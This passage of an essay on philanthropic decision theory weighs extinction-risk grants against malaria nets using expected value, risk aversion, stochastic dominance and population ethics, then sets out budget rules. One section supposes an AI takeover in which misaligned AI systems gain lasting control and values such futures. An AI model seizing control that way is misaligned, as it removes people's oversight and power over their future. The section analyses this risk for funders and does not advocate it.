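These objections show that the hypothesis is unproven, but someone who maximizes expected value needs only to give it some probability. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that, after this century, it falls to one in ten million per century. In the second case the future would contain 10¹⁷ lives, so the one-in-a-billion grant now saves about a million lives in expectation.

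The same reply works less well for the dominance test, which limits how much an enormous prize can count. With a Laplace background, the grant passes only if the IQR is at least about 7 × 10¹² LE, fifty times the IQR required if success were certain to bring a vast future. A small chance that the danger will pass can restore the expected-value case for the grant, but a risk-averse funder may still refuse it.

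Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that change in more complicated ways and to efforts whose effects last for different lengths of time. Duration matters to a funder because a treaty or an institution might reduce risk for several centuries. But in the constant-risk model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth only N times as much as removing it for one.

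### Which worlds a grant saves

Even if the average future is good, the futures that a particular grant saves may not be. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* illustrates this with two hypotheses about human psychology. Either violence will keep declining until people live in peace, or some of it is permanent and will keep producing wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to end either kind of world, but a world war is more likely to end the violent kind, so preventing world wars disproportionately saves violent worlds.

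Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people are peaceful, which makes the future worth +10, and a 20 per cent chance that they are violent, which makes it worth −20. The average future is then worth +4. If asteroids are equally likely to destroy either kind of world, saving a world from an asteroid is also worth +4 on average. But suppose war would destroy 3 per cent of peaceful worlds and 30 per cent of violent ones. About 71 per cent of the worlds destroyed by war would be violent, so saving a world from war is worth about −11 on average.

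People who replied to Trammell pointed out that nuclear war could start by accident, which would be little evidence about human nature. Trammell agreed that work against nuclear war might therefore be much like asteroid defence. Another reply was that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so a war that begins in one crisis is weak evidence about how people will behave for the next million years. These are good reasons to think the effect is smaller than in the example, but they don't eliminate it. A funder should estimate the value of the future assuming that her grant made the difference, and that estimate can differ between causes.

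The selection can also favour a cause. Trammell notes that persuading people to care about more kinds of beings might reduce the risk of war, but only if the persuasion works. The worlds it saves would therefore tend to be kinder.

The average future might also be bad. Survival has positive expected value only if the good futures outweigh the bad ones when both are weighted by probability. If good and bad futures would be equally large and intense, the good ones only need to be more likely. If the bad ones would be ten times as intense, their probability has to be below one in eleven.

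In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson expects that future people will be more likely to seek happiness than misery for their descendants, and that they will succeed more often than chance, especially with better technology. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also favours survival, but puts little weight on the idea that survivors could always change course if things went badly. That seems right, because a civilization that creates a miserable future is unlikely to decide to end it.

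A grant can also make extinction more likely. Thorstad's example is research on deflecting asteroids, which Ord opposes because people could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. If a grant prevents extinction with probability p and causes it with probability q, its expected value is (p − q) × a. A q one-tenth the size of p reduces the expected value by a tenth, a much milder penalty than under the dominance test.

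### If someone else would use the space

Most estimates of the value lost if humans go extinct assume that the universe stays empty afterwards. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists others who might settle it: another species from Earth, extraterrestrials, or an AI that people built and lost control of.

Let c be the share of humanity's future resources that others would use if humanity died out, and let k be the value they would get from each unit of those resources, relative to what people would get. The value of survival is then

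a × (1 − c × k).

If we went extinct and others used 90 per cent of the resources as well as we would have, our survival would be worth 0.1a. If they used that 90 per cent half as well, it would be worth 0.55a. If their civilizations would be bad, k is negative and our survival is worth more than a, because it prevents them from using those resources.

A tenfold cut in the value of preventing extinction hardly affects the choice between extinction-risk work and malaria nets. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a grant that lowers extinction risk by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation before the cut and one million after it. But the cut could matter a great deal to a funder choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future if humanity survives.

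Replacement also creates a problem for the third premise, independence. A universe with many civilizations has a wide background, but its neighbours are also more likely to take humanity's place. Suppose the funder thinks the universe is either nearly empty, with a background scale of 10¹⁰ LE and 10¹⁶ lives at stake, or crowded, with a scale of 10²⁰ LE. If neighbours would replace humanity completely in the crowded universe, the long shot achieves nothing there, while the safe grant's 100 lives still count. The safe grant then gives a better chance that the total exceeds a very low threshold, because only the crowded universe is at all likely to produce totals that low. The long shot therefore cannot dominate the safe grant, however wide the crowded universe's background is.

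Complete replacement is an extreme assumption. In the crowded universe, the one-in-a-billion grant needs a prize of only about 10¹¹ LE to dominate, so it could still dominate if neighbours replaced all but one part in 100,000 of what humanity would have achieved. The background also includes civilizations much too far away to reach our descendants' part of space and replace them, so a funder can consistently believe that the universe contains many civilizations and that none of them will ever come here.

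### Why AI takeover is a different loss

An AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended aims gain lasting control, may leave a civilization behind even if every human dies. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate in which this possibility changed people's estimates of extinction by a large factor. The researcher Fin Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at far below 1 per cent, because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. William MacAskill gave 1 to 5 per cent for reaching a point this century from which intelligent life on Earth would never recover. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that AI successors probably would not matter morally, and put the risk that, without a moratorium, misaligned AI destroys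 the biosphere at about 90 per cent.

Mogensen suggested that if we count surviving AIs as intelligent life from Earth, engineered pandemics may be the main way for that life to die out. A pandemic would spare most other species, but he doubted that any of them would evolve a technological culture like ours.

The gain from preventing an AI takeover is the value of a future under human control minus the value of the AI's future. The value of the AI's future depends on whether the AI systems are conscious, how they live and what they do to anyone else, so a funder who treats every takeover as worthless could misjudge the gain. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* treats takeovers by valueless superintelligence as worthless, and counts them as a failure to survive even if some people live on.

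The table compares this gain with the gain from preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone. Unless a row gives another figure, the human future is worth +100, the AI's future is worth 0 and there are no aliens.

| What would happen | Gain from preventing the pandemic | Gain from preventing the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Space stays empty after a pandemic | 100 | 100 |
| Aliens would use 90% of the space as well as people would, but the AI would keep them out | 10 | 100 |
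| The AI's future is worth +50 | 100 | 50 |
| The AI's future is worth −100 | 100 | 200 |
| The human future is worth −50 and the AI's is worth −100 | −50 | +50 |

In the second row, a takeover is ten times as bad as a deadly pandemic because the AI also takes the space that aliens would have used. This depends on whether the AI would try to expand and could do so. A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* thought many AI catastrophes would leave room for alien civilizations. In the last row, preventing human extinction is harmful, but alignment is still worthwhile because it replaces a very bad future with a less bad one.

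For the dominance test, whether our future would be better than the AI's matters much more than how much better it would be, because halving a vast amount of value still leaves a vast amount. If there is a real chance that the AI's future would be better, alignment work might replace a better future with a worse one, and the funder has to treat it like a grant that could backfire.

Alignment may do better than other extinction-risk work on independence, because its benefits may be larger when the rest of the universe is worse. If most distant civilizations have also lost control to AI systems, how such systems behave affects both the value of the rest of the universe and how bad a takeover here would be. Suppose a human future is worth +1 in either case, and an AI's future is worth +0.5 if AI civilizations tend to be good and −0.5 if they tend to be bad. Preventing a takeover then gains 0.5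 when the rest of the universe is good and 1.5 when it is bad, so the grant works as insurance. But the effect reverses if people still control most civilizations. Learning that those civilizations were bad would then lower our estimate of the human future, and with it the value of keeping people in control.

AI also complicates Thorstad's argument. *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils by controlling civilization and managing the other risks. If risk then fell from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent per century, the expected value of the future would grow from four centuries' worth to about ten thousand. But an AI that powerful could also make a bad future permanent. One reply to Trammell therefore warned against approaches that might produce an "almost aligned" AI, which might create a future worse than an empty one.

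This makes the quality of the future as important as its existence. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that improving good futures may even deserve priority over avoiding near-term catastrophe. Forethought models the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, raising it to 100 per cent increases expected value by a quarter, while doubling the value of the future if we survive doubles expected value.

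In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen objected that extinction is permanent, while improvements to values or institutions tend to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is more likely than extinction, partly because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely. If he is right, a funder who maximizes expected value may support AI governance even if preventing extinction is no longer her main reason.

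### When the expected value is undefined

All these calculations assume that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson argues that it may not have one, even if every possible future contains only a finite amount of value. The problem arises for anyone who counts lives equally regardless of when they occur, adds up their value and ranks options by the expected total.

The Pasadena game shows how an expected value can fail to exist. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this happens on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ/n. The prize is a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives

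1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

We can make the terms add up to any number by changing their order. The game does not set an order, so it has no expected value.

In Wilkinson's more realistic model, life spreads through space in clusters that eventually become too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out or found another, and it is at least as likely to found one as to die. If the two are equally likely, the chance that the clusters last for more than T years in total falls only in proportion to 1/√T, so a future a hundred times as large is only ten times less likely. Larger and larger futures therefore contribute more and more to the expected value. If the average life in them might be good or bad, the positive and negative parts of the sum are both infinite, so the expected value is undefined.

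If a funder gives this model any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, whatever other models she considers. If expected value is her only guide, she then cannot say that saving a child is better than doing nothing. Tarsney's model of the size of the universe has the same problem if average welfare might be positive or negative, because large volumes are also too probable in it for total welfare to have an expected value.

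Wilkinson's repair, Invariant Value Theory, changes how we take the average. We rank an option's outcomes from worst to best, cut off the same small fraction of probability at each end, and average the rest. We then take the limit of that average as the fraction shrinks to zero. To compare two options, we match outcomes of the same rank and average the differences between them. Saving a child in every possible future now counts as an improvement, as it should.

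The repair also implies that, if very good futures are more likely than equally bad ones, any increase in the chance of survival is better than any certain, finite benefit. A grant that lowered the risk of extinction by 10⁻³⁰ would then be better than saving everyone now alive. Wilkinson finds this surprising and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value implies it. This implication amounts to fanaticism, so a funder who already doubts expected value because it is fanatical has reason to doubt the repair too.

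She might also object that the theory violates the independence axiom, which requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of a third option. Cutting equal amounts from each end may also look arbitrary, but Wilkinson answers that only this method values every symmetrical gamble at its midpoint.

A funder could also avoid the problem by being sensitive to risk. In Wilkinson's model, her expected utility is finite if her utility grows no faster than the cube root of value, and falls no faster than that for bad futures. But she would then be risk-averse about good outcomes and risk-seeking about bad ones. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't help, because a utility function that keeps the contribution of good futures finite and is risk-averse throughout gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity. Wilkinson concludes that solving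 the problem doesn't require risk sensitivity, though he allows that a more troublesome model of the future could again give a reason to adopt it.

Stochastic dominance can still rank some options because it doesn't require calculating an average. Saving a child in every possible future dominates doing nothing. Making good futures more likely and bad ones less likely, without changing the chance of extinction, also dominates doing nothing.

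Preventing extinction is harder to settle. If a surviving humanity could create either a very good or a very bad future, raising the chance of survival makes both extremes more likely, so it doesn't dominate doing nothing. Wilkinson nevertheless includes it among the cases that can be decided by dominance. Adding background value with a Laplace or Cauchy distribution, however wide, doesn't change the result, because extremely bad totals remain much more likely to come from humanity's own future than from the background.

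If survival could only be good, the grant can still dominate saving the 100 lives, but only if p is at least about s divided by the scale of the background. This threshold applies even if the prize has infinite expected value. Invariant Value Theory, by contrast, favours the grant however small p is.

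## Other arguments from a large world to the same priority

Tarsney's argument assumes that the funder cares about total value, that uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe is wide with large tails, and that the grant's results are independent of that background value. Three other arguments start respectively from theories on which value is not a sum, from the long series of choices a person makes, and from the choices of similar people in other parts of the universe. Of these, only the argument about similar people gives a risk-averse funder a further reason to make a one-in-a-billion grant, and it shares several assumptions with Tarsney's.

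### If value is not a sum

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it seems to give little reason to care how many people the future contains. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the example of ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people at 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, an average utilitarian always prefers to raise the ten billion, because creating new people can never lift the average above 1.5.

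Suppose the world also contains people whom neither option affects, with an average welfare of zero. If there are more than about 3.3 billion of them, raising the ten billion to 2 leaves the overall average below 1.5, so creating enough new people does better.

The general reason is simple. If N people have an average welfare of c and we add n people with an average of w, the new average is

c + n(w − c)/(N + n).

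When N is far larger than n, our choices barely change the denominator, so the best option is the one with the largest n(w − c). This is the rule of critical-level utilitarianism, which values each new life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level. Here that level is c, the average welfare of the background population.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism converges with critical-level utilitarianism in this way as the background grows, as do views on which each extra life adds less value as the population gets larger. Several egalitarian theories converge instead with prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare after giving extra weight to the worse off. One theory they examine does not become additive. It gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight it gives the next worse-off person, and in a large enough world it ranks a tiny benefit to one person above an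 astronomical benefit to someone slightly better off.

To see what average utilitarianism implies about extinction, they assume that ten billion people are alive with an average welfare of 1. They put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and assume that, if humanity avoids it, 10¹⁷ people with an average welfare of 2 will follow. The background average is zero. The table converts their results into the value of a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk, counting a life with a welfare of 1 as one LE.

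| Theory | Background population | Value of the cut (LE) |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 20 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 40,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 200 million |
| Total utilitarianism | Any | 200 million |

The 10¹³ figure is a cautious count of past mammals that gives less weight to animals with small brains and short lives, and 10²⁰ is a low estimate of past vertebrates. With no background population, an average utilitarian should save the 100 people, but she should switch to the long shot once the background population exceeds about 20 billion. In the first two rows, a tenfold increase in the number of future people would change almost nothing, because the future population is already far larger than everyone else combined.

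In the 2022 version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas express the result as a trade-off between welfare and extinction risk. With no background population, an average utilitarian would accept a fall in everyone's welfare from 1.5 to 1 only if it cut extinction risk by 25 percentage points. With a background population of 10²⁰, a cut of 2.5 in 100 million would be enough.

The same mathematics can make extinction an improvement. If the background consists mostly of advanced civilizations with an average welfare of 3, a human future at 2 lowers the average. With 10²⁰ people in that background, the one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk is worth minus 100 million LE, even though every future person would be happy. If the background consists mostly of wild animals whose lives are slightly bad, an average utilitarian should welcome new lives that are bad but less bad than the animals'.

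She could avoid this by averaging only over people her choices can still affect. But Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who do so can defeat each other's aims. Suppose Ann can create one person now with welfare 0 or one person later with welfare −1. Bob will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the earlier person, that person will be dead when Bob chooses, so he ignores them and creates the one person at 6. If she creates the later person, he creates the three people at 5, because they raise the average more. Ann therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

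None of this bears on risk aversion, because Tarsney and Thomas assume that an average utilitarian maximizes expected average welfare. Their result widens Tarsney's first premise to cover a funder who doesn't care about total welfare, but she can't necessarily use the dominance argument. Suppose she knows the size of the background population but not its average welfare. Humanity's survival would move the world's average part of the way towards the average welfare of future people, raising a low average and lowering a high one. If there is any chance that the background average exceeds our descendants', preventing extinction makes the highest averages less likely, so it cannot dominate. A funder who is risk-averse about the average may still favour preventing extinction as insurance against a low average.

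### One choice in a long series

Suppose an avalanche has trapped ten hikers, and a rescue leader can either save four for certain or take an even chance of saving all ten or none. Zhao grants in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that many of us would save the four. But almost everyone would prefer to gamble if the leader had to set a policy for 100 such avalanches. Gambling every time would save 500 people on average instead of 400, with only a 2.8 per cent chance of saving no more than the safe policy.

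Zhao builds an argument for maximizing expected moral value on this change of mind:

1. Over a long series of independent choices, anyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse prefers always taking the option with the higher expected value.
2. Each moral choice under uncertainty belongs to a long series.
3. We should judge each choice by the series it belongs to.
4. We should therefore take the option with the higher expected value each time.

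The first step holds, even if the choices are all different, because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number. "Extraordinarily risk-averse" means that the badness of a loss grows at least exponentially with its size. One such person would rather lose $50 for certain than take a one in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

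Zhao defends the third step with two principles. Under resolute choice, a person should form the best plan for her whole life and keep to it, even on occasions when she would rather not. Under rule consequentialism, she should follow the rule she would most like everyone to follow. A leader who plays safe at every avalanche gets a series of results that she herself thinks worse than the alternative.

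The argument from resolute choice is weaker for someone near the end of her life, who has less reason to follow a plan for a whole lifetime. Zhao accepts that resolute choice may permit such a person to choose the safer option. The appeal to rule consequentialism avoids this problem, but a risk-averse person can ask why she should follow a rule for everyone when her own choice won't change what anyone else does. Zhao replies that such a person would be making an unjustified exception for herself. That is a reasonable point about fairness, but it is no longer an argument about the best attitude to risk.

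Others disagree about how much long series of gambles can prove. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that Buchak's theory gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory when people evaluate extended courses of action. Stefánsson (2018), in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, examines the argument from repeated gambles against moderate risk aversion and concludes that its strongest version depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion should doubt.

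The series may also have to be very long. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers a series of these gambles to the same number of certain cures only if the series contains more than 2,540 gambles. With a logarithmic utility function, the number is about 5,060.

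Wilkinson mistakenly says that 11 gambles are enough to overtake the safe option under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². After 11 gambles there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody has been cured, and the series scores about 1.1, against 11 for the safe option. The gambles overtake the safe option only after about 320,000 repetitions. In the hikers' case, eight avalanches are enough with the same risk function, because the gamble's advantage is larger compared with its risk.

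A long series of decisions does not help with the one-in-a-billion grant. Humanity has only one future to save, so a thousand such grants amount to a single gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of success, which will still almost certainly fail. Zhao excludes series in which the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others, and preventing extinction is an especially clear example.

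The funder's other decisions add too little risk to serve as the background for the one-in-a-billion grant. Wilkinson does prove that enough other risky choices can lead most risk-averse people to follow expected value even on a choice they face only once, and notes that this is an instance of Tarsney's effect. But if the funder makes 10,000 other grants, each with a standard deviation of 100 lives, their total has a standard deviation of 10,000 lives, and the one-in-a-billion grant needs a spread of about 10¹¹. Zhao's argument therefore gives a health funder a good reason to stop being risk-averse about ordinary programmes, but it gives no one a reason to fund extinction-risk work.

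### If similar people elsewhere choose as she does

Evidential decision theory values an option by how good the world is likely to be, given that someone chooses it. Causal decision theory counts only what her choice would bring about. The standard example is Newcomb's Problem, in which she can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidentialist takes only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get the million. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice cannot change what is already inside.

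Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidentialists must in practice maximize expected value when they make moral decisions. In a vast universe, an evidentialist funder probably has many counterparts who reason much as she does and face similar choices. If she makes the long-shot grant, that is evidence that many of them make theirs. Their results matter as much as hers, so she should compare what happens if they all choose the long shot with what happens if they all save the 100 people.

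The table shows how this changes the gamble if each funder lives in a different civilization and chooses exactly as she does. Each success would secure 10¹⁶ lives.

| Number of funders | Lives saved if all play safe | Chance that at least one long shot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | One in a billion |
| One million | 10⁸ | 0.1% |
| One billion | 10¹¹ | 63% |
| Ten billion | 10¹² | 99.995% |

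With ten billion funders, the long shots are almost certain to do far more good than the safe grants. This argument therefore applies to a grant that she makes only once, while Zhao's does not. The funders must live in different civilizations, because funders on the same planet face the same future.

The argument makes several empirical assumptions:

- Very many agents elsewhere, and ideally infinitely many, face similar choices with similar stakes.
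- Her choice gives her evidence about theirs beyond what she could already infer from her own desires.
- More of them tend to choose as she does than tend to choose the opposite.
- The result of one agent's choice reveals less and less about the results of others' as they get farther away.

Wilkinson also assumes that welfare in distant places counts as much as welfare here, and that it can be summed across places. The argument can work even if the correlation between agents is weak. If a funder's choice makes each distant funder only one percentage point more likely to choose the same way, the argument requires about a hundred times as many distant funders as it would if they were all certain to match her choice. Agents who tend to do the opposite are a problem only if they are in the majority, which would require her to be an unusual sort of agent.

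For any finite number of agents, someone with a sufficiently extreme attitude to risk can still reject the option with the higher expected value. If there are infinitely many agents, that option produces the better outcome with probability 1, provided outcomes are compared by their total value over larger and larger regions of space and time. Any risk-averse theory that prefers a better outcome to a worse one must then favour that option too.

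She doesn't have to be sure there are infinitely many such agents. Wilkinson thinks even a probability of one in a thousand is enough, because a small chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. A funder who puts a ceiling on utility can reject this reasoning. Wilkinson answers that the chance is probably not small, since several leading theories of cosmology imply infinitely many such agents, and that ignoring a 10 per cent chance of an infinite gain would be bizarre.

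The assumption about results is the weakest. Luck in different galaxies should be mostly independent, but some of the facts that determine whether a grant succeeds may be the same everywhere. Perhaps no civilization can make advanced AI safe, or perhaps civilizations that survive tend to be cruel. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that survival is bad in every civilization. If a trillion funders all choose the long shot, there is still a 10 per cent chance that their successes make the universe worse. More funders raise the stakes without reducing that risk, so a risk-averse evidentialist has at least as much reason to refuse the long shot as she had before.

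The argument requires thin tails, because averaging works only if each grant's outcome has a finite variance. In Wilkinson's cluster model, survival has no expected value, so the average does not converge as more civilizations are included.

Most funders are probably unsure which decision theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist in this position should act as an evidentialist even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be true. They argue that she should hedge towards a theory that implies much higher stakes, as evidential decision theory does when her choice is evidence about a great many other choices. But hedging in this way is close to maximizing expected value across theories, so a funder who has doubts about expected value may have the same doubts about the wager.

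### How independent the arguments are

The table compares each argument with the four premises of Tarsney's.

| Argument | What it replaces | What it shares with Tarsney's argument | Does it cover a one-off extinction-scale grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney and Thomas | Concern for total value, with other theories of value | A large population that the grant does not affect | Yes, but only for people who already maximize expected value |
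| Zhao | The wide background, with a long series of choices; dominance, with loyalty to a plan or rule | Concern for total value; independent risks | No |
| Wilkinson | The wide background with large tails, with many similar agents | Concern for total value; independent risks; a weak form of dominance | Yes, if enough civilizations contain similar funders |

Only Tarsney's argument and Wilkinson's evidential argument still apply to a risk-averse funder considering the one-in-a-billion grant. They make up for some of each other's weaknesses, since Tarsney's is strongest if the universe is finite and Wilkinson's if it is infinite. Tarsney and Thomas assume causal decision theory to treat everyone beyond our reach as background, but an evidentialist can use Wilkinson's argument instead.

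Both arguments fail, however, if the same unknown fact determines everywhere whether survival is good. They also work only if human beings are a tiny part of what matters. For Tarsney's argument, the animals that have lived on Earth can be enough to meet this condition, but Wilkinson's requires other civilizations. If a funder gives no weight to animals, both arguments therefore depend on the universe being populated beyond Earth.

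This limits how much confidence she can gain by combining them. Suppose she thinks each argument has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one is sound would be 84 per cent. But if both require a universe full of other civilizations, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that ours is like that, the chance that at least one is sound cannot exceed 70 per cent. Wilkinson's argument gives her substantial extra support if her main doubt about Tarsney's is whether the background has large tails, but almost none if she doubts that other civilizations exist.

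## Setting the weight in a funding decision

A funder who finds the argument from background uncertainty plausible still has to decide how much of her budget to base on it. That decision depends at least as much on her attitude to risk as on the size of the universe.

### Six steps from an attitude to a budget

1. Identify the attitude to risk. Suppose another donor will make whichever of the two grants the funder turns down. The total is then the same whatever she does, so if she still wants the safe grant to be hers, she cares about her own impact and the background shouldn't move her. That attitude is easier to defend in someone giving away her own savings than in a foundation.
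2. Estimate s/p. With malaria nets at $5,000 a life, s/p is twice the dollar cost of lowering extinction risk by one basis point. An average over the whole field is easier to support with evidence, but it includes cheap early work. She needs the cost for the next grant, even if she has to guess it.
3. Choose a range for the IQR, including only the uncertainty that would remain if she knew what survival was worth. An IQR of 10⁹ LE takes only slight doubt about the average human life, while 10¹² LE takes some moral weight for fish and other vertebrates. She should lean towards the low end, because even a modest chance of a narrow background counts heavily in the test.
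4. Compare the two numbers. If the IQR is at least 1.4 times s/p, dominance requires the long shot for anyone who cares about the total. If it is smaller, dominance permits either grant, and her own degree of caution has to settle the choice.
5. Check that expected value favours the long shot. If a basis point costs less than about $4 billion, the people now alive are enough to show this. Above that price the case depends on future people. If the safe grant turns out to have the higher expected value, a wide background supports the safe grant instead.
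6. Set the budget share. A funder who is sure of her attitude can simply follow it until returns fall. If she is torn between attitudes, she has to combine them somehow, and the method she picks can matter more than anything in the first five steps.

### One budget and three attitudes

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between malaria nets and an AI safety programme. Spending it all on nets would save 20,000 people. The programme lowers extinction risk by one basis point per billion dollars, which is about half the reduction per dollar that Grilo's median funding bar requires. Spending it all on the programme would therefore give a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. That makes s/p 2 × 10⁹, and the programme dominates once the IQR reaches 2.8 × 10⁹ LE. The programme also has the higher expected value, since it would save an expected 80,000 of the people now alive.

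For example, she might give 40 per cent credence to maximizing expected value, 35 per cent to world-level risk aversion and 25 per cent to difference-making risk aversion. If she divides the money in the same proportions and spends each share according to its rule, $40 million goes to AI safety and $25 million to nets, whatever the background is like.

The other $35 million depends on the background. The table shows how many millions of dollars go to AI safety if she is so averse to world-level risk that she chooses nets whenever dominance permits, which is the assumption most favourable to nets. The middle columns apply if part of her uncertainty also affects the value of survival, so that only a tenth or a hundredth of the IQR is left once she holds those shared unknowns fixed.

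| Total IQR (LE) | All independent | A tenth independent | A hundredth independent | Survival might well be bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10¹⁰ | 75 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10¹¹ | 75 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| 10¹² | 75 | 75 | 75 | 40 |

The AI safety budget jumps from $40 million to $75 million at a single point, and each tenfold cut in the independent part moves that point down one row. In the last column the budget never rises, because an IQR of 10¹² LE is far too narrow to make up for a real chance that survival would be bad. AI safety still keeps the $40 million in that column, as long as good futures outweigh bad ones in expectation.

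The argument from background uncertainty can therefore shift at most $35 million, the share that matches her credence in world-level risk aversion. A foundation with 60 per cent credence in expected value, 35 per cent in world-level risk aversion and 5 per cent in difference-making would move from $60 million to $95 million. An individual donor with credences of 20, 20 and 60 per cent would move only from $20 million to $40 million. Someone with very little credence in world-level risk aversion can set aside uncertainty about the rest of the universe and focus on estimating how much it costs to reduce extinction risk by a basis point.

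She may not know which row applies to her. If she thinks the independent IQR is either 10⁹ or 10¹² LE, she shouldn't average the two budgets, because her doubt about the IQR is part of her background uncertainty. The programme dominates only if she gives the narrower background less than about a 36 per cent chance.

Returns will also fall as the programme grows. If later grants cost $10 billion per basis point, those grants require an IQR of 2.8 × 10¹⁰ LE, so the jump happens one row lower in the table.

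### Three ways to combine the rules

Philosophers developed the main methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and the same methods can handle uncertainty about risk. The table applies them to the $100 million, assuming that the whole IQR is independent and the programme cannot backfire.

| Method | To AI safety, IQR 10⁹ LE | To AI safety, IQR 10¹⁰ LE or more |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most credible rule | $100 million | $100 million |
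| Maximize across the rules | $100 million | $100 million |
| Divide in proportion to credence | $40 million | $75 million |

Following the most credible rule is simple and needs no common scale, but it ignores theories to which this funder gives 60 per cent of her credence. The result also depends on how she groups the theories. If she treats the two kinds of risk aversion as one theory, that theory has 60 per cent of her credence and the decision may switch to nets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended this method but later gave it up, because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the person takes seriously.

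A similar rule is to choose the option most likely to be right. She would buy nets at an IQR of 10⁹ LE, where 60 per cent of her credence favours them, and fund AI safety at 10¹⁰ LE, where 75 per cent favours it. This rule at least uses all her credences, but it ignores how much is at stake, and with three or more options it can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

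Maximizing across the rules does take account of the stakes. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) gives the example of someone with one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism, who can lie to avoid a trivial embarrassment. Suppose lying scores −100 on the Kantian theory and 2 on the utilitarian one, while telling the truth scores 10 and 1. Telling the truth then has an expected score of 4, compared with −32 for lying, so it is the better option even though she probably ought to lie. This verdict seems sensible, since the possible wrong in lying is much greater than the possible benefit.

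But the same method makes the funder's credences almost irrelevant. The natural common unit for her is a life saved for certain, which all three rules can value equally. If the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, the AI safety programme is worth 10¹¹ lives under expected value, and the nets are worth 20,000. Even if the programme is worth nothing under the other two rules, she should fund it unless her credence in expected value is below one in five million. With 10⁵² future lives, to choose the nets she would need to be more certain that expected value is wrong than anyone can be about anything.

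Expected value has this power because the future could be vast, and it is the only rule that counts a small chance of such a future at full size. If only people now alive counted, the programme would be worth 80,000 lives by expected value, and that rule would need a credence of 25 per cent to prevail. As with the evidentialist's wager, a funder who doubts expected value has little reason to trust a method that relies on it.

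William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who defend maximizing across moral theories, reply that fanaticism is a problem for ordinary uncertainty too, and that any solution there will probably also work here. Baker doubts this. A ceiling on utility may protect someone from Pascal's mugger, but some credible moral theories have no ceiling, and any credence in one of them brings very large values back into the calculation. The dominance threshold doesn't help either, because it limits what a small chance of a huge improvement can require, whereas these three rules can agree about how good every outcome is and differ only about how to choose.

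The rule with the largest stakes may not favour AI safety. Suppose the 2023 scores from Rethink Priorities used the same units for every rule. This funder's credences would then give the long-term risky existential-risk project 47,000 units per $1,000 in favour and 50,000 against. Difference-making risk aversion, with a quarter of her credence, would slightly outweigh the other two rules combined. But a small change in the conversion rate between the rules could reverse that result.

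One remedy is to rescale the rules so that each has the same gap between its best and worst options. With only two options, this amounts to voting by credence, so the funder again chooses whichever grant is more likely to be right. Baker objects that rescaling removes the sensitivity to stakes that made maximizing attractive, because a rule under which the two grants are nearly equal gets as much weight, per point of credence, as one under which the choice matters enormously.

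If the funder divides the budget among the rules in proportion to her credence in each, she doesn't need a common unit, and multiplying one rule's values can't give it the whole budget. Counting risk aversion as one theory or several also makes no difference, because splitting a rule splits its credence too. However, she almost certainly does less good by any single rule's standard than she could. Some shares may also be too small to pay for anything, which is a problem for an individual donor but hardly for a foundation.

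Proportional division is the best of the three for a funder with real doubts about how to treat risk. Maximizing gives a more decisive answer, but that answer depends on an assumption about scale that she can't check. A funder who is already confident in expected value needs neither method and should diversify only when returns fall.

### What large funders did in 2025 and 2026

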